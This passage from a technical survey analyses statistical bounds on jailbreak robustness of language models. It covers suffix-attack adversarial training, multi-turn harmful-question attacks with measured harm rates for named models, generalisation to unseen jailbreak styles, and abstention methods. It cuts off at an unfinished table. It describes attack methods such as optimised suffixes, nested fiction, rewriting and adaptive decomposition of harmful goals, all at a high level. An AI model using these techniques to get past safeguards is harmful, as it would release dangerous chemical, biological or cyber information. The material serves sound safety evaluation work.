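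The ranking also depends on the decoder, because a phrase that is short in one code can be long in another. A compression certificate remains valid under any decoder chosen in advance, since it only bounds the risk over D. But a prediction about unseen styles needs the code to match what gradient descent finds easy to learn in a particular pretrained model, and nobody has a proven description of that. Attackers also search for cases where a learned rule goes wrong, so even a mostly general rule may fail badly on the style that reaches deployment.

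The impossibility theorems hold for every algorithm, including those that prefer simple functions. In the cut-off example, a preference for one cut-off helps in one case and hurts in the other. A preference gives a guarantee only when combined with an assumption about the task. Ben-David gives an example that assumes smoothness, meaning that harmful and safe inputs mostly lie in separate clusters. Under this assumption, giving each new input the label of its nearest training example has a provable error bound. But the bound requires some training data in every region where deployment inputs fall, and in 20 dimensions, halving its sampling term takes about two million times as much data.

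The missing theorem for safety fine-tuning might be that, with probability at least 1 − η, training produces a general rule, and that any general rule fails on at most a fraction r of the prompts in any style. The failure rate on a new style, averaged over training runs, would then be at most r + η. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language-model theory by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), lists the mathematical bounds of safety guarantees among the field's open challenges. The difficulty here is showing that η is small. More prompts from the 20 known styles cannot show this, because the narrow rule passes every test on those styles that the general rule passes.

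## Bounds over a set of attacks specified in advance

No guarantee covers every new jailbreak style, but a developer can bound the failure rate over attacks specified in advance. The developer specifies either the changes an attacker may make to a prompt or a random process that generates attacks. The bound helps against a new style only if the specification covers that style.

### The worst attack in a set

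Let N(x) be the set of prompts that an attacker can make from x, including x itself. For example, it might contain every version of x with up to 20 extra tokens at the end. The adversarial risk of a model h is

R_N(h) = E_D[ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(h, x′) ],

which is the probability that a random prompt from D has at least one variant on which the model fails.

The earlier theory carries over almost unchanged, because "some variant of x succeeds" is also a loss of 0 or 1. A developer who could check every variant of 3,000 independent prompts and found no failures would have certified an adversarial risk of at most 0.1%. But an attack algorithm tries only a tiny fraction of the possible 20-token strings, so a search that finds no failures does not show that the model is safe on all of them.

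Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, avoid the search by replacing the maximum with random draws. They work with small changes to images and define a distribution of changes for each image. The averaged adversarial risk is the probability that the model fails after one random change. The averaged-max risk is the probability that it fails after at least one of k random changes. These satisfy

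averaged risk ≤ averaged-max risk ≤ R_N(h).

Both quantities lie below the adversarial risk R_N(h), so an upper bound on either does not give an upper bound on R_N(h). Suppose that, for every prompt, one variant in a million defeats the model. The averaged risk is then 0.0001% and the averaged-max risk with 100 draws is 0.01%, but the adversarial risk is 100%.

Viallard and colleagues also prove that R_N(h) exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total-variation distance between the randomly changed inputs and the worst-case inputs. In this example the distance is almost 1, and a developer can't calculate it without knowing the worst-case inputs. This bound is useful only when the randomly changed inputs resemble the worst-case ones.

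Their PAC-Bayes bound on the averaged risk is the Seeger form with n + 1 in place of 2√n, where n is the number of original examples. The number of changes drawn for each example does not appear in the bound. Rewordings of the same prompt are not independent, so a hundred rewordings of each of 5,000 prompts count as 5,000 examples. As before, the bound for a majority vote is twice the bound for the average model.

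The experiments used votes over small decision trees. To tell handwritten 1s from 7s, Viallard and colleagues trained a vote against a standard attack and computed bounds from 5,000 examples. On test data, the averaged risk was 2.1%, with a bound of 6.5%, and the averaged-max risk with 100 draws was 2.5%, with a bound of 14.3%. These bounds are informative, but the certified attacks targeted the prior's vote, with a little random noise added afterwards, whereas a real attacker would target the finished model. This mattered little on this task, where the ordinary attack without the noise gave an error of 2.8%, but it can matter much more for chat models. In tests by Cao and colleagues, rewritten requests succeeded three times as often when the attacking model responded to the target's own answers.

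The set of attacks in these experiments contains only small changes to pixels, so it does not include new jailbreak styles. Translating a request or turning it into fiction is not a small change by any similar measure.

### Training against one set and meeting a larger one

An attacker may have more options than the developer trained for. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, analyse this case. Let A(x) be the attacks used in training and B(x) a larger set that contains them. The gap between the adversarial risk in deployment and the measured one splits into two parts:

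R_B(h) − R̂_A(h) = [R_B(h) − R_A(h)] + [R_A(h) − R̂_A(h)].

More data from D shrinks the last bracket, which is the ordinary generalisation gap, but not the middle bracket, which comes from the extra attacks.

To bound it, Dai and colleagues treat the model as a feature extractor φ followed by a final classifier. They define the variation of φ over a set of attacks as

V(φ, B) = E_D[ max over x₁, x₂ in B(x) of ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ],

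the largest distance that an attacker can put between two versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. If the classifier and the loss have Lipschitz constants of at most σ and ρ, then

R_B(h) ≤ R_A(h) + ρ · σ · V(φ, B).

To prove the bound, let x′ be the attack in B(x) with the highest loss. The original input x belongs to A(x), so the highest loss in A(x) is at least the loss on x. The extra attacks therefore raise the highest loss by at most the difference between the losses on x′ and x. The Lipschitz constants limit this difference to ρσ times the distance between the features of x′ and x. Averaging over x gives the bound.

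The developer can measure V(φ, A) but not V(φ, B). Dai and colleagues connect them with an expansion function, an increasing function s with s(0) = 0 and V(φ, B) ≤ s(V(φ, A)) for every φ that the model class allows. If φ is linear and an attacker can move the input by a distance of up to r, the variation is proportional to r. So if B allows three times the distance that A does, s(v) = 3v. But if A(x) contains only x, the measured variation is always zero, and in general no expansion function exists.

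The same thing happens with a new style. Suppose A(x) contains a request in 20 known styles and B(x) adds a 21st. A flexible feature extractor could give all 20 versions the same features, which makes V(φ, A) zero, and give the 21st completely different ones. No function s with s(0) = 0 can then bound V(φ, B) by s(V(φ, A)). A developer would have to rule out such extractors by assumption.

The theory still suggests penalising variation over the known attacks during training. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues trained an image classifier against small changes to the pixels and tested it on spatial distortions absent from training. The penalty raised accuracy on the distorted images from 0.8% to 34.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. When an attacker could choose the most damaging of all the tested attacks, accuracy rose from 0.3% to only 11.8%. They also measured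 variation in 315 saved networks and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope related variation over the known attacks to variation over the larger set. This result is encouraging for attacks defined by distance, but it does not prove that other networks behave the same way, and they write that their bounds "can be quite loose".

### Short attacks in training, long attacks in deployment

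For suffix attacks, in which an attacker appends an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request, length is a natural measure of the larger set. Longer suffixes succeed more often but take more compute to generate during training. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) study how long the training attacks need to be.

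They answer this for a linear-attention model, a transformer reduced to a single layer without the usual non-linear step. Its input is a list of N examples, each a vector of d numbers with a label, where every label is the same hidden weighted sum of the vector's entries. The model must predict the label of one more vector. An attacker appends M further examples and may move each vector by a distance of up to ε, so M plays the part of the suffix length. Training uses M_train such examples and the later attack uses M_test. The expected squared error under attack is then at most

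O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴).

The last fraction is the fourth power of √M_test / M_train. If the test attacks become 100 times as long, the developer can keep this ratio constant by making the training attacks only ten times as long.

The proof assumes that the vectors and the hidden weights come from Gaussian distributions, and that training starts from a particular small initialisation and runs for infinite time. Training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. Attack lengths may be at most of order N, and ε must grow in proportion to √d. The theory averages over the whole distribution of tasks, so the bound does not depend on the number of training tasks and gives no certificate from a finite sample.

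Take training at length 10 and an attack of length 100. The ratio is √100/10 = 1, compared with 0.32 for an attack of length 10, so the last term becomes 100 times as large. The exact theorem behind the formula allows a fuller calculation. If the entries of each vector are independent with variance 1, it reduces to

error ≤ 2d · [g(M_test)/g(M_train)² + 1],

where g(M) = (N + M + 1 + d)/(N + M) + ε²dM²/(N + M)². The table uses d = 20, N = 100 and ε = √20.

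| Training length | Attack length | √M_test / M_train | Upper limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.32 | 49 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.00 | 240 |
| 32 | 100 | 0.31 | 47 |

Training at length 32 brings the error bound for the long attack back to about where it was for the short one, as the square-root rule predicts. But the bound can never fall below 2d, or 40, while a model that always predicts zero has an error of d/2, or 10, whatever the attacker does. The theorem therefore describes how the error might grow with attack length, but it can't certify that the trained model is better than one that always predicts zero.

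The experiments on real language models are better evidence for the rule. Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with seven or eight billion parameters against suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When the test used the same method of finding suffixes as the training, the success rate rose with √M_test / M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. The results were less consistent with other methods. For Llama 3, the correlation was 0.76 with the method used in training and between −0.12 and 0.26 with four others. Fu and colleagues point out that two of those four methods hardly ever succeeded after training, so their success rates had little variation to correlate. Training at length 20 reduced the success of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. This training took 12 to 14 hours, while training at length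 50 took 18 to 20.

They also tested two attacks that are not suffixes: repeated rewriting by an attacking model and nested fiction. The table shows how often these succeeded on 100 harmful requests.

| Suffix length in training | Rewriting, Vicuna 7B | Rewriting, Qwen2.5 7B | Nested fiction, Vicuna 7B | Nested fiction, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84% | 71% | 76% | 89% |
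| 5 | 53% | 20% | 39% | 0% |
| 20 | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 55% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

Training on suffixes stopped nested fiction attacks completely, although neither model had trained on them. It also made rewriting attacks less successful, but training on longer suffixes didn't reduce their success further. The theory predicts neither result, since nested fiction and rewriting both change the request itself. Fu and colleagues suggest that suffix attacks and other attacks may work by different mechanisms.

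The set of all suffixes includes any text an attacker can append to a request, such as a persuasive argument or a fictional frame in ordinary words. It would therefore include any new style of attack that only adds text after the request. But the models were trained only on the suffixes that one search method found, which are a very small part of the set.

### A random process that generates conversations

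A developer can also define a random process that generates attacks and measure how often they succeed. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) does this for conversations, where an attacker can spread a harmful goal over several questions that each look less harmful. It uses 68 goals, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime, with 100 related questions for each, written by language models. Its framework, C3LLM, draws a random sequence of these questions and puts them to the model under test. GPT-4o judges whether any reply reveals the harmful information.

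They defined four such processes. One picks questions at random and sometimes adds a known jailbreak text. Two others move between questions with similar meanings, and one of these always ends close to the harmful goal. The fourth, adaptive process chooses the next question based on whether the model refused the last one. The questions within a conversation then depend on one another, but the conversations are still independent draws, which is all the statistics require.

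If k of n conversations are harmful, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true rate runs from p_L to p_U, where

P(k or more harmful, if the rate is p_L) = 0.025,
P(k or fewer harmful, if the rate is p_U) = 0.025.

These are exact binomial probabilities. The opening section's upper limit for a held-out test is the one-sided version, which puts the whole 5% on the upper side. When k is 0, p_L is 0 and p_U is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Wang and colleagues drew 50 conversations for each goal and process, so the upper limit is 7.1% when there are no failures. An upper limit of 0.1% would require about 3,700 conversations without a failure.

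The table gives the median interval over the 40 cybercrime goals for two of the processes. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
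| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.0–7.1% |

Wang and colleagues' headline figure, a certified lower bound of 70%, comes from DeepSeek-R1 with random questions. The median lower bound across the cybercrime goals was 72.1%, so the bound was that or lower for half of them.

The certificate for gpt-oss-120b depends strongly on the process. Its median intervals under the two processes do not overlap, although the model and the goals are the same. In 95 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and process, Claude Sonnet 4's certified lower bound for conversations was more than five points above its harm rate when the questions were asked one at a time. A developer who certified that model on single prompts would have underestimated its risk in conversation.

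### Proof of danger and support for safety

The two ends of an interval support different conclusions. Suppose the harm rate under a stated process is R_A. An attacker who can run that process, and perhaps others too, can do at least as well by choosing the best one:

harm rate under the attacker's best process ≥ R_A ≥ p_L.

A lower bound still holds when attackers invent new styles of attack, because a new style only adds to their options. If 72% of conversations generated by a simple random process are harmful, the model is dangerous whatever other attacks people discover.

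The upper limit p_U applies only to the harm rate under the stated process, and another process may succeed every time. Nova Premier's upper limit of 7.1% applies to questions that three language models wrote in 2025 and does not cover next year's attacks.

Errors by the judge also affect the two limits differently. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 10% of all conversations as harmful, the lower limit of 72.1% would fall to 62.1%, which is still alarming. If it missed harm in 10% of them, the upper limit would more than double, from 7.1% to 17.1%.

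To support a safety claim, a developer needs the upper limit, preferably one that accounts for choosing among candidates. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives a method for safety judges that classify inputs by following written instructions. The developer generates a fixed pool of candidate instructions from training data, tests each candidate on separate data, and computes its one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, dividing δ among the candidates. A candidate qualifies only if its limit is below the target, and sometimes none does. With 20 candidates, δ = 0.05 and no misses on 1,000 malicious inputs, the limit is about ln(20/0.05)/1,000, or 0.6%.

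This bound limits the miss rate directly, but only for malicious inputs from one stated distribution, so it gives no guarantee for attack styles absent from that distribution.

### One prompt, many possible answers

The narrowest specification is a single prompt. Because a chat model samples its answers, even a fixed prompt has some probability p of producing a harmful answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on p.

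The upper limit comes from sampling answers and computing a Clopper–Pearson interval. When harm is rare, the sample nearly always contains no harmful answers, so the interval's lower limit is zero. The lower bound therefore comes directly from the model's probabilities. The model assigns a probability to each token in an answer, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If the tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.005, the answer has a probability of 0.00001. Adding up the probabilities of the different harmful answers found so far gives a lower bound on p, since any undiscovered ones can only increase the total. The calculation can stop at the point where an answer becomes harmful, because the answer counts as harmful however it continues.

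This lower bound holds with certainty rather than 95% confidence, as long as the judge's definition of harm is right. In three of the four experiments, the judge was a list of keywords, which can also appear in harmless sentences. The bound there strictly applies to keyword matches rather than to harm.

The lower and upper bounds were very far apart. With a budget of 1,000 tokens per run on two models, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B, the lower bounds were at most 0.00013%, while the upper bounds from sampling ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. An upper bound of 28.4% corresponds to only 11 sampled answers, none of them harmful, so a larger budget would lower it quickly.

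Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that the model cannot be certified for safety. Those answers do rule out a claim that harm is impossible, but a positive lower bound on the probability of harm proves danger only if it is large enough to matter. At a probability of 0.00013%, an attacker would need about 500,000 attempts for an even chance of one harmful answer.

A new jailbreak style always falls outside this specification, because rewording the request produces a different prompt with its own value of p. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts.

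### Widening the specification

A developer could try to include new styles by making the random attack process more varied. Wang and colleagues allow for a second language model that rewrites each question as the conversation develops. The statistical guarantee still holds if this model counts as part of the attack process, and the model might produce styles that nobody has listed.

However, the certificate would limit only the average over everything the process generates, and that average can be low even if the model fails completely on a rare style. Attackers can use whichever styles the process rarely generates, so the developer would also need a reason to think that real attackers invent styles in a similar way.

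A worst-case bound covers every input in its set. If the set N(x) contained every text a person would recognise as the same harmful request, it would include all future jailbreak styles, and a low adversarial risk over it would be the guarantee developers want. But nobody can search such a set. The true adversarial risk would also be close to 100% if even one style worked on most requests, and no valid bound could be lower than the true risk.

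## Treating jailbreak styles as a random sample

The two-level model assumes that each jailbreak style is an independent draw from a population of styles. Each style has its own distribution of prompts, and the prompts in that style are independent draws from that distribution. The 21st style then comes from the same population as the first 20, so data on the first 20 carry information about it.

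The model comes from meta-learning, where a system uses many observed tasks to prepare for future ones. Pentina and Lampert, in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (2013), take it from Baxter (2000), who called the population of tasks an "environment". *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (2020) uses an equivalent model for domain generalisation, which studies predictors that must work on kinds of data not seen in training.

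### Counting styles

Suppose a model fails a style if its failure rate on prompts in that style is above 1%, and let q be the share of the population of styles that it fails. The developer freezes the model, draws k styles that played no part in training, and finds that the model passes all of them. The 3/n rule then applies with styles in place of prompts, and its exact form gives, at 95% confidence,

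q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

If a model fails on none of 20 randomly sampled jailbreak styles, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate across styles is 13.9%. If it fails on one, the limit is 21.6%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 styles with no failures. The 20 altered styles on which Hu and colleagues tested their models could therefore support a limit of 14% at best, and only if they were a random sample.

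This calculation assumes that the developer knows which styles the model passes. In practice the developer tests m prompts per style, and a style with a failure rate just above 1% still gives a clean result with probability β = 0.99^m. A random style then gives a clean result with probability at most 1 − q(1 − β), so if all k styles are clean, the limit becomes

q ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/k)) / (1 − β).

| Styles | Prompts per style | Total prompts | Upper limit on q |
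|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 21.9% |
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 14.6% |
| 20 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 20 | 6,000 | 5.5% |
| 300 | 300 | 90,000 | 1.0% |

With 20 styles, increasing the prompts per style from 300 to 100,000 lowers the limit by less than one percentage point. Spreading the original 6,000 prompts over 300 styles instead of 20 lowers it from 14.6% to 5.5%. Even a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts in every style would fail about 90 times in 90,000, so a real test would have to allow a few failures per style, which makes the limits somewhat looser.

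### When the developer trained on the styles

Counting gives a valid guarantee only if the developer chose the model without looking at the k styles. If the developer trained on them, the guarantee must include a term for model complexity, as it does with prompts. Two-level PAC-Bayes bounds provide this term.

Pentina and Lampert's proof has two steps. The first treats each style, together with its training prompts, as a single data point. It bounds the gap between the average true failure rate on the k observed styles and the expected failure rate on a new one. The second bounds the gap between the true and measured failure rates on the observed styles. The proof therefore assumes a shared distribution twice, once for styles and once for prompts.

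Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, tighten the result. Their theorem allows the learner to retrain on data from each new task. A deployed model meets a new jailbreak style without retraining, and in that case, with m prompts in each of k styles, their bound reduces to

R_new(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2km/δ)] / (2(m − 1)) ) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2k/δ)] / (2(k − 1)) ).

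R_new(Q) is the expected failure rate on a prompt in a new style, and R̂(Q) is the average failure rate on the training prompts. The first square root is the prompt term, which shrinks as m grows. The second is the style term, which depends on k and not on m. The table uses the KL divergence of 63.1 from the 80-bit safety-judge adaptor, with δ = 0.05.

| Styles | Prompts per style | Prompt term | Style term |
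|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 20 points | 135 points |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 0.6 points | 135 points |
| 300 | 1,000 | 20 points | 35 points |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 21 points | 3.6 points |

With 20 styles the bound is vacuous, even for this tiny adaptor and a million prompts per style. If the KL term were zero, the style term would still be 42 points. The older bound is looser because its KL divergence is not under a square root. For 300 styles its style-level term is 386 points, compared with 35 in Amit and Meir's bound.

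Later versions, such as those in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025), replace the square root with a form like Seeger's, which is tighter near zero error. If the adaptor had no true failures on the sampled styles, a Seeger bound over styles would lower the limit from 35% to about 21% for 300 styles, and from 3.6% to 0.24% for 30,000. However, no developer has 30,000 independent jailbreak styles.

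### From the average to the share of styles

A low average error can hide complete failure on some styles, so *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) instead bounds the share of domains on which the error exceeds a threshold t. This share is q in the style count.

Their bound depends on how freely the available models can succeed on some styles while failing on others. Take a set of styles and split it into two groups. If, for every possible split, some model has an error below t − α on the first group and above t on the second, the models "shatter" the set. The domain shattering dimension d is the size of the largest such set. Suppose some model in the class has an error comfortably below t on every style in the population. Training on k random styles to minimise the error on the worst one then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

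q ≤ O( [d · ln²k + ln(1/δ)] / k ).

They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no training method can do much better in general. The choice of objective still matters. If one model has an error of 30% on every style and another has 0% on half of them and 50% on the other half, ordinary training picks the second because its average error is lower. But if the highest acceptable error is 30%, the second model fails on half the styles and the first fails on none.

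Shattering d styles takes at least 2^d different models, so adaptors of exactly 80 bits can shatter at most 80 styles. For files this short, applying the Occam bound to styles instead of prompts gives an explicit limit on q. If the adaptor passes all k training styles, and there are enough prompts to determine which styles it passes, then q is at most about 66/k. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 6,600 training styles, compared with 300 held-out styles.

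*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) reduces the labelling needed if the developer accepts a model that fails a small share γ of the sampled styles. The total number of labelled prompts is then roughly proportional to 1/γ instead of k. With 300 styles and γ = 5%, that is about 15 times fewer, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of styles must still be large, and the limit on q can't fall below γ.

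### A new style as a mixture of known ones

A developer who doesn't want to assume random sampling can assume that a new style resembles a mixture of known ones. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, prove a bound of this type. Let T be the distribution of prompts in the new style, D₁ to D_k the distributions of the known styles, and π₁ to π_k non-negative weights that sum to 1. Then

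R_T(h) ≤ Σᵢ πᵢ · R_Dᵢ(h) + L · W₁(T, Σᵢ πᵢDᵢ),

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the new style and the mixture, measured in the model's internal features, and L limits how fast the loss changes with those features. The bound holds for any weights, so the best mixture gives the tightest limit. If the new style is exactly a mixture, the distance is zero and the failure rate is at most that of the worst known style. In the running example, where an overall risk of 0.1% allows at most 2% on any one style, the limit would be 2%.

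But a mixture only changes how often each known style occurs. For example, a mixture of fiction and translation might be half fictional stories in English and half plain requests in Zulu. A fictional story in Zulu combines the two styles and need not be close to any mixture of them. Attackers can easily combine styles, and the leftover distance then has to account for the whole effect of the combination.

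Nobody can measure that distance without prompts in the new style. Yeom and colleagues also derive a version from quantities that a developer can optimise during training. They treat one known domain as if it were new and bound its feature distance from the others by an alignment loss, a measure of scatter and the diameter of the feature space. However, no Wasserstein distance can exceed that diameter, and the other two terms are never negative, so this bound is never tighter than the diameter alone. The formula can't certify a model against a new style, but it may still lead to a good training objective, and Yeom and colleagues report strong results on standard domain-generalisation benchmarks.

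### Why attackers break the sampling assumption

Even if new styles did come from a fixed population, attackers would not use them at random. The limit on q comes from solving (1 − q)^k = 0.05, so if q is at that limit, an attacker who draws k styles from the same population has a 95% chance of finding one that works. Even after a model passes 300 styles, an attacker who tries 300 more could have a 95% chance of success. Once attackers share the successful style, it can make up most of the harmful traffic, although it was a tiny share of the population.

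The population of jailbreak styles also changes in response to the model. Attackers study refusals and design the next style around them, so the 21st style may come from a different population than the 20 the developer sampled. Styles are not independent either, because people copy and adapt published jailbreaks.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu analyse the extreme case, in which an adversary chooses every domain. Their motivating example is diagnostic tools trained on data from large hospitals and then used in rural areas. No absolute guarantee is possible in this case. They consider all the classifiers in the class that have low error on every known domain, and guarantee only that the learned classifier does about as well on the new domain as the worst of these. For a large safety judge, these probably include one that handles the first 20 styles correctly and misses the 21st every time, so the guarantee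 would permit a 100% failure rate on the 21st style.

A small labelled sample from the new domain doesn't reduce the worst-case amount of data needed from the known domains. It begins to help only when it is nearly large enough to train on by itself.

The limit also depends on how styles are defined. A developer could split each of 20 styles into 15 subtypes, count 300 passes and claim a limit of 1% instead of 14%, without collecting any new data. That claim would be invalid because subtypes of the same style are not independent draws. Merging styles, on the other hand, can hide failures. If one kind of fictional framing always defeats the model but makes up only 0.5% of prompts in the "fiction" style, the model can still pass that style at a threshold of 1%.

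### Collecting attacks at random

A developer could make the sampling assumption approximately true by choosing a population it can sample, such as every attack attempt that users of a particular service make in a given month. It would draw attempts at random from the full records, including unsuccessful ones. Annotators would assign each attempt to a style under a written rule, before learning whether it worked. Repeated attempts by one person would count as a single draw, and the model must not have trained on the sampled attempts.

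A random sample of attempts contains common styles more often, so q becomes the share of attempts whose style defeats the model. The developer can also estimate how much of the population the sample missed. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next attempt has an unseen style is the fraction of sampled attempts whose style occurs exactly once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee for this estimate by McAllester and Ortiz (2003). With N attempts, the error is at most

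1/N + 2.42 · √(ln(4/δ)/N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 attempts each have a style that occurs nowhere else in the sample. The estimate is 1%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 5.1 points, and the upper limit is 6.1%. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 260,000 attempts.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the closest application to language-model safety. It bounds the probability that the next session with an AI system produces a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. The tester decides what counts as a new kind, for example any failure the existing fixes would not prevent. Whatever the definition, adding a failure to the record must never turn a familiar kind into a new one.

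Developers usually check their results during testing and stop when the results look good. A developer who waits for 300 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure gets many chances to be lucky, so the usual 95% limit no longer holds. Li and colleagues correct for this with an imaginary bet against the claim that the probability of a new kind of failure is still at least u. In the simplest version, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the stake by 1 + u, and each session with one multiplies it by u. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, however often the developer checks. For u = 1%, reaching that value takes 302 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure. The full method starts new bets throughout testing, so an early failure does not ruin the result, but it needs somewhat longer runs.

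On records of real coding-agent sessions, their limits were tighter than those from Good–Turing, even without a correction for repeated checking. They also extend the method to tests whose tasks come from a different distribution than deployment, provided the developer knows how the two distributions differ. Developers rarely know how attackers will respond to a release, so they would have to keep sampling afterwards, and each certificate would cover only the attacks from its own period.

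## Guarantees that come from abstaining or from testing for shift

A system that may decline an input does not have to label it correctly. The impossibility argument used two judges that agree on every prompt from the training distribution D but give opposite labels to prompts in a new style. If both judges refer every prompt in that style to a person, neither makes an error on it, and the developer no longer needs to know which judge they have. The developer still needs to show that the system declines the right prompts, because a system could avoid all errors by declining everything, which would make it useless.

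### Confidence thresholds and repeated mistakes

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies when a language model should stop reasoning and abstain, traces the theory to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener on the trade-off between accuracy and the share of inputs answered. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the theory to deep networks in 2017. Their method uses the network's highest label probability as its confidence and rejects inputs whose confidence is below a threshold, which is set to keep the error rate under a target with high probability. Later methods use a held-out sample to set such thresholds for any black-box model.

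Developers can also train a language model to abstain, but *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent benefit of this training comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

A threshold set on a sample from D has a guarantee only for D. An attacker who finds an input that the classifier confidently gets wrong can send it repeatedly. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, demonstrate this with handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and built two deployment samples, each half ordinary letters. The other half was capitals in the first sample and, in the second, one misclassified image of each letter, copied 3,000 times with a single pixel slightly changed.

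SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain, rejected 46% of the sample with capitals and had an error rate below 1% on that sample. It rejected only 24% of the sample with copies, slightly more than the 21% of ordinary letters it rejected, and it mislabelled the copies. Goldwasser and colleagues did better by using the unlabelled deployment images to decide what to reject. Even a simple classifier trained to tell training images from deployment images kept error low while rejecting few ordinary letters.

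### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call their framework PQ learning, after their names for the training and deployment distributions. (These are D and D′ here, and have nothing to do with the PAC-Bayes prior and posterior.) The learner receives n labelled prompts from D and n unlabelled prompts from D′. It returns a judge h and a set A of inputs to accept. Two rates measure the result:

err = P(x is in A and h(x) is wrong), with x drawn from D′,
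rej = P(x is not in A), with x drawn from D.

A PQ learner must keep err + rej at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every D and D′.

The second rate covers ordinary prompts because no useful limit on deployment rejections can hold for every D′. If all deployment prompts are in an unknown style, the learner may have to reject them all. The general relation is

rejections on D′ ≤ rej + TV(D, D′),

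where TV is the total-variation distance. If 30% of traffic moves to a new style and nothing else changes, the system may reject up to 30% of prompts on top of its usual rate.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron, their main algorithm, chooses judges from a fixed class H:

1. Train a judge h that makes no errors on the labelled prompts, and provisionally accept every input.
2. Search H for a rival judge c that agrees with h on every training prompt and disagrees with it on as many accepted deployment prompts as possible.
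3. If the best rival disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the deployment prompts, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is an ordinary training problem. The developer gives each accepted deployment prompt the opposite of h's label, repeats every training prompt n + 1 times with its original label, and trains on the mixture. Because of the repetition, one training error outweighs all the deployment disagreements together.

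In a toy case adapted from Goldwasser and colleagues, each prompt is a number between 0 and 1, and a judge labels one interval harmful and everything else safe. All 1,000 training prompts are safe, so the harmful interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training prompts. Without deployment data, a developer who wanted no errors would have to reject every prompt in these gaps, which cover nearly the whole range.

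Of 1,000 unlabelled deployment prompts, 300 are in a new style and lie in a single gap, and no other gap contains more than eight. The judge h labels everything safe, and ε is 5%. In the first round, a rival that labels the crowded gap harmful disagrees with h on 30% of the deployment prompts, so Rejectron rejects that gap. In the second round, the best rival disagrees on only eight prompts, or 0.8%, which is below ε, so the algorithm stops. On the accepted prompts, h makes no errors if the new style is harmful, and at most eight if the harmful interval is in another gap. A new prompt from D rarely falls in the rejected gap, so the rejection has little effect on ordinary users.

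The general proof has the same two parts. The correct labelling rule f belongs to H and agrees with h on the training prompts, so it is one of the possible rivals. If h accepted and mislabelled more than a share ε of the deployment prompts, f would disagree with it on those prompts and Rejectron could not stop. So when Rejectron stops, h has accepted and mislabelled at most a share ε of the deployment prompts.

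For the rejections, no rival disagrees with h on any training prompt, so Rejectron accepts all of them. Each round also rejects more than a share ε of the deployment prompts, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. A region that so few judges define, and that contains no training prompts, probably contains few new prompts from D. With d the VC dimension of H, the limit on these rejections is about 2d·log₂(2n)/(εn). Lowering ε reduces errors but allows more rounds, and so more rejections. The two limits are equal at roughly

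ε = √(2d·log₂(2n)/n),

which is of order √(d/n) if we ignore logarithms. The table gives this limit for each rate at 95% confidence, with n prompts of each kind.

| Class of judges | VC dimension | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
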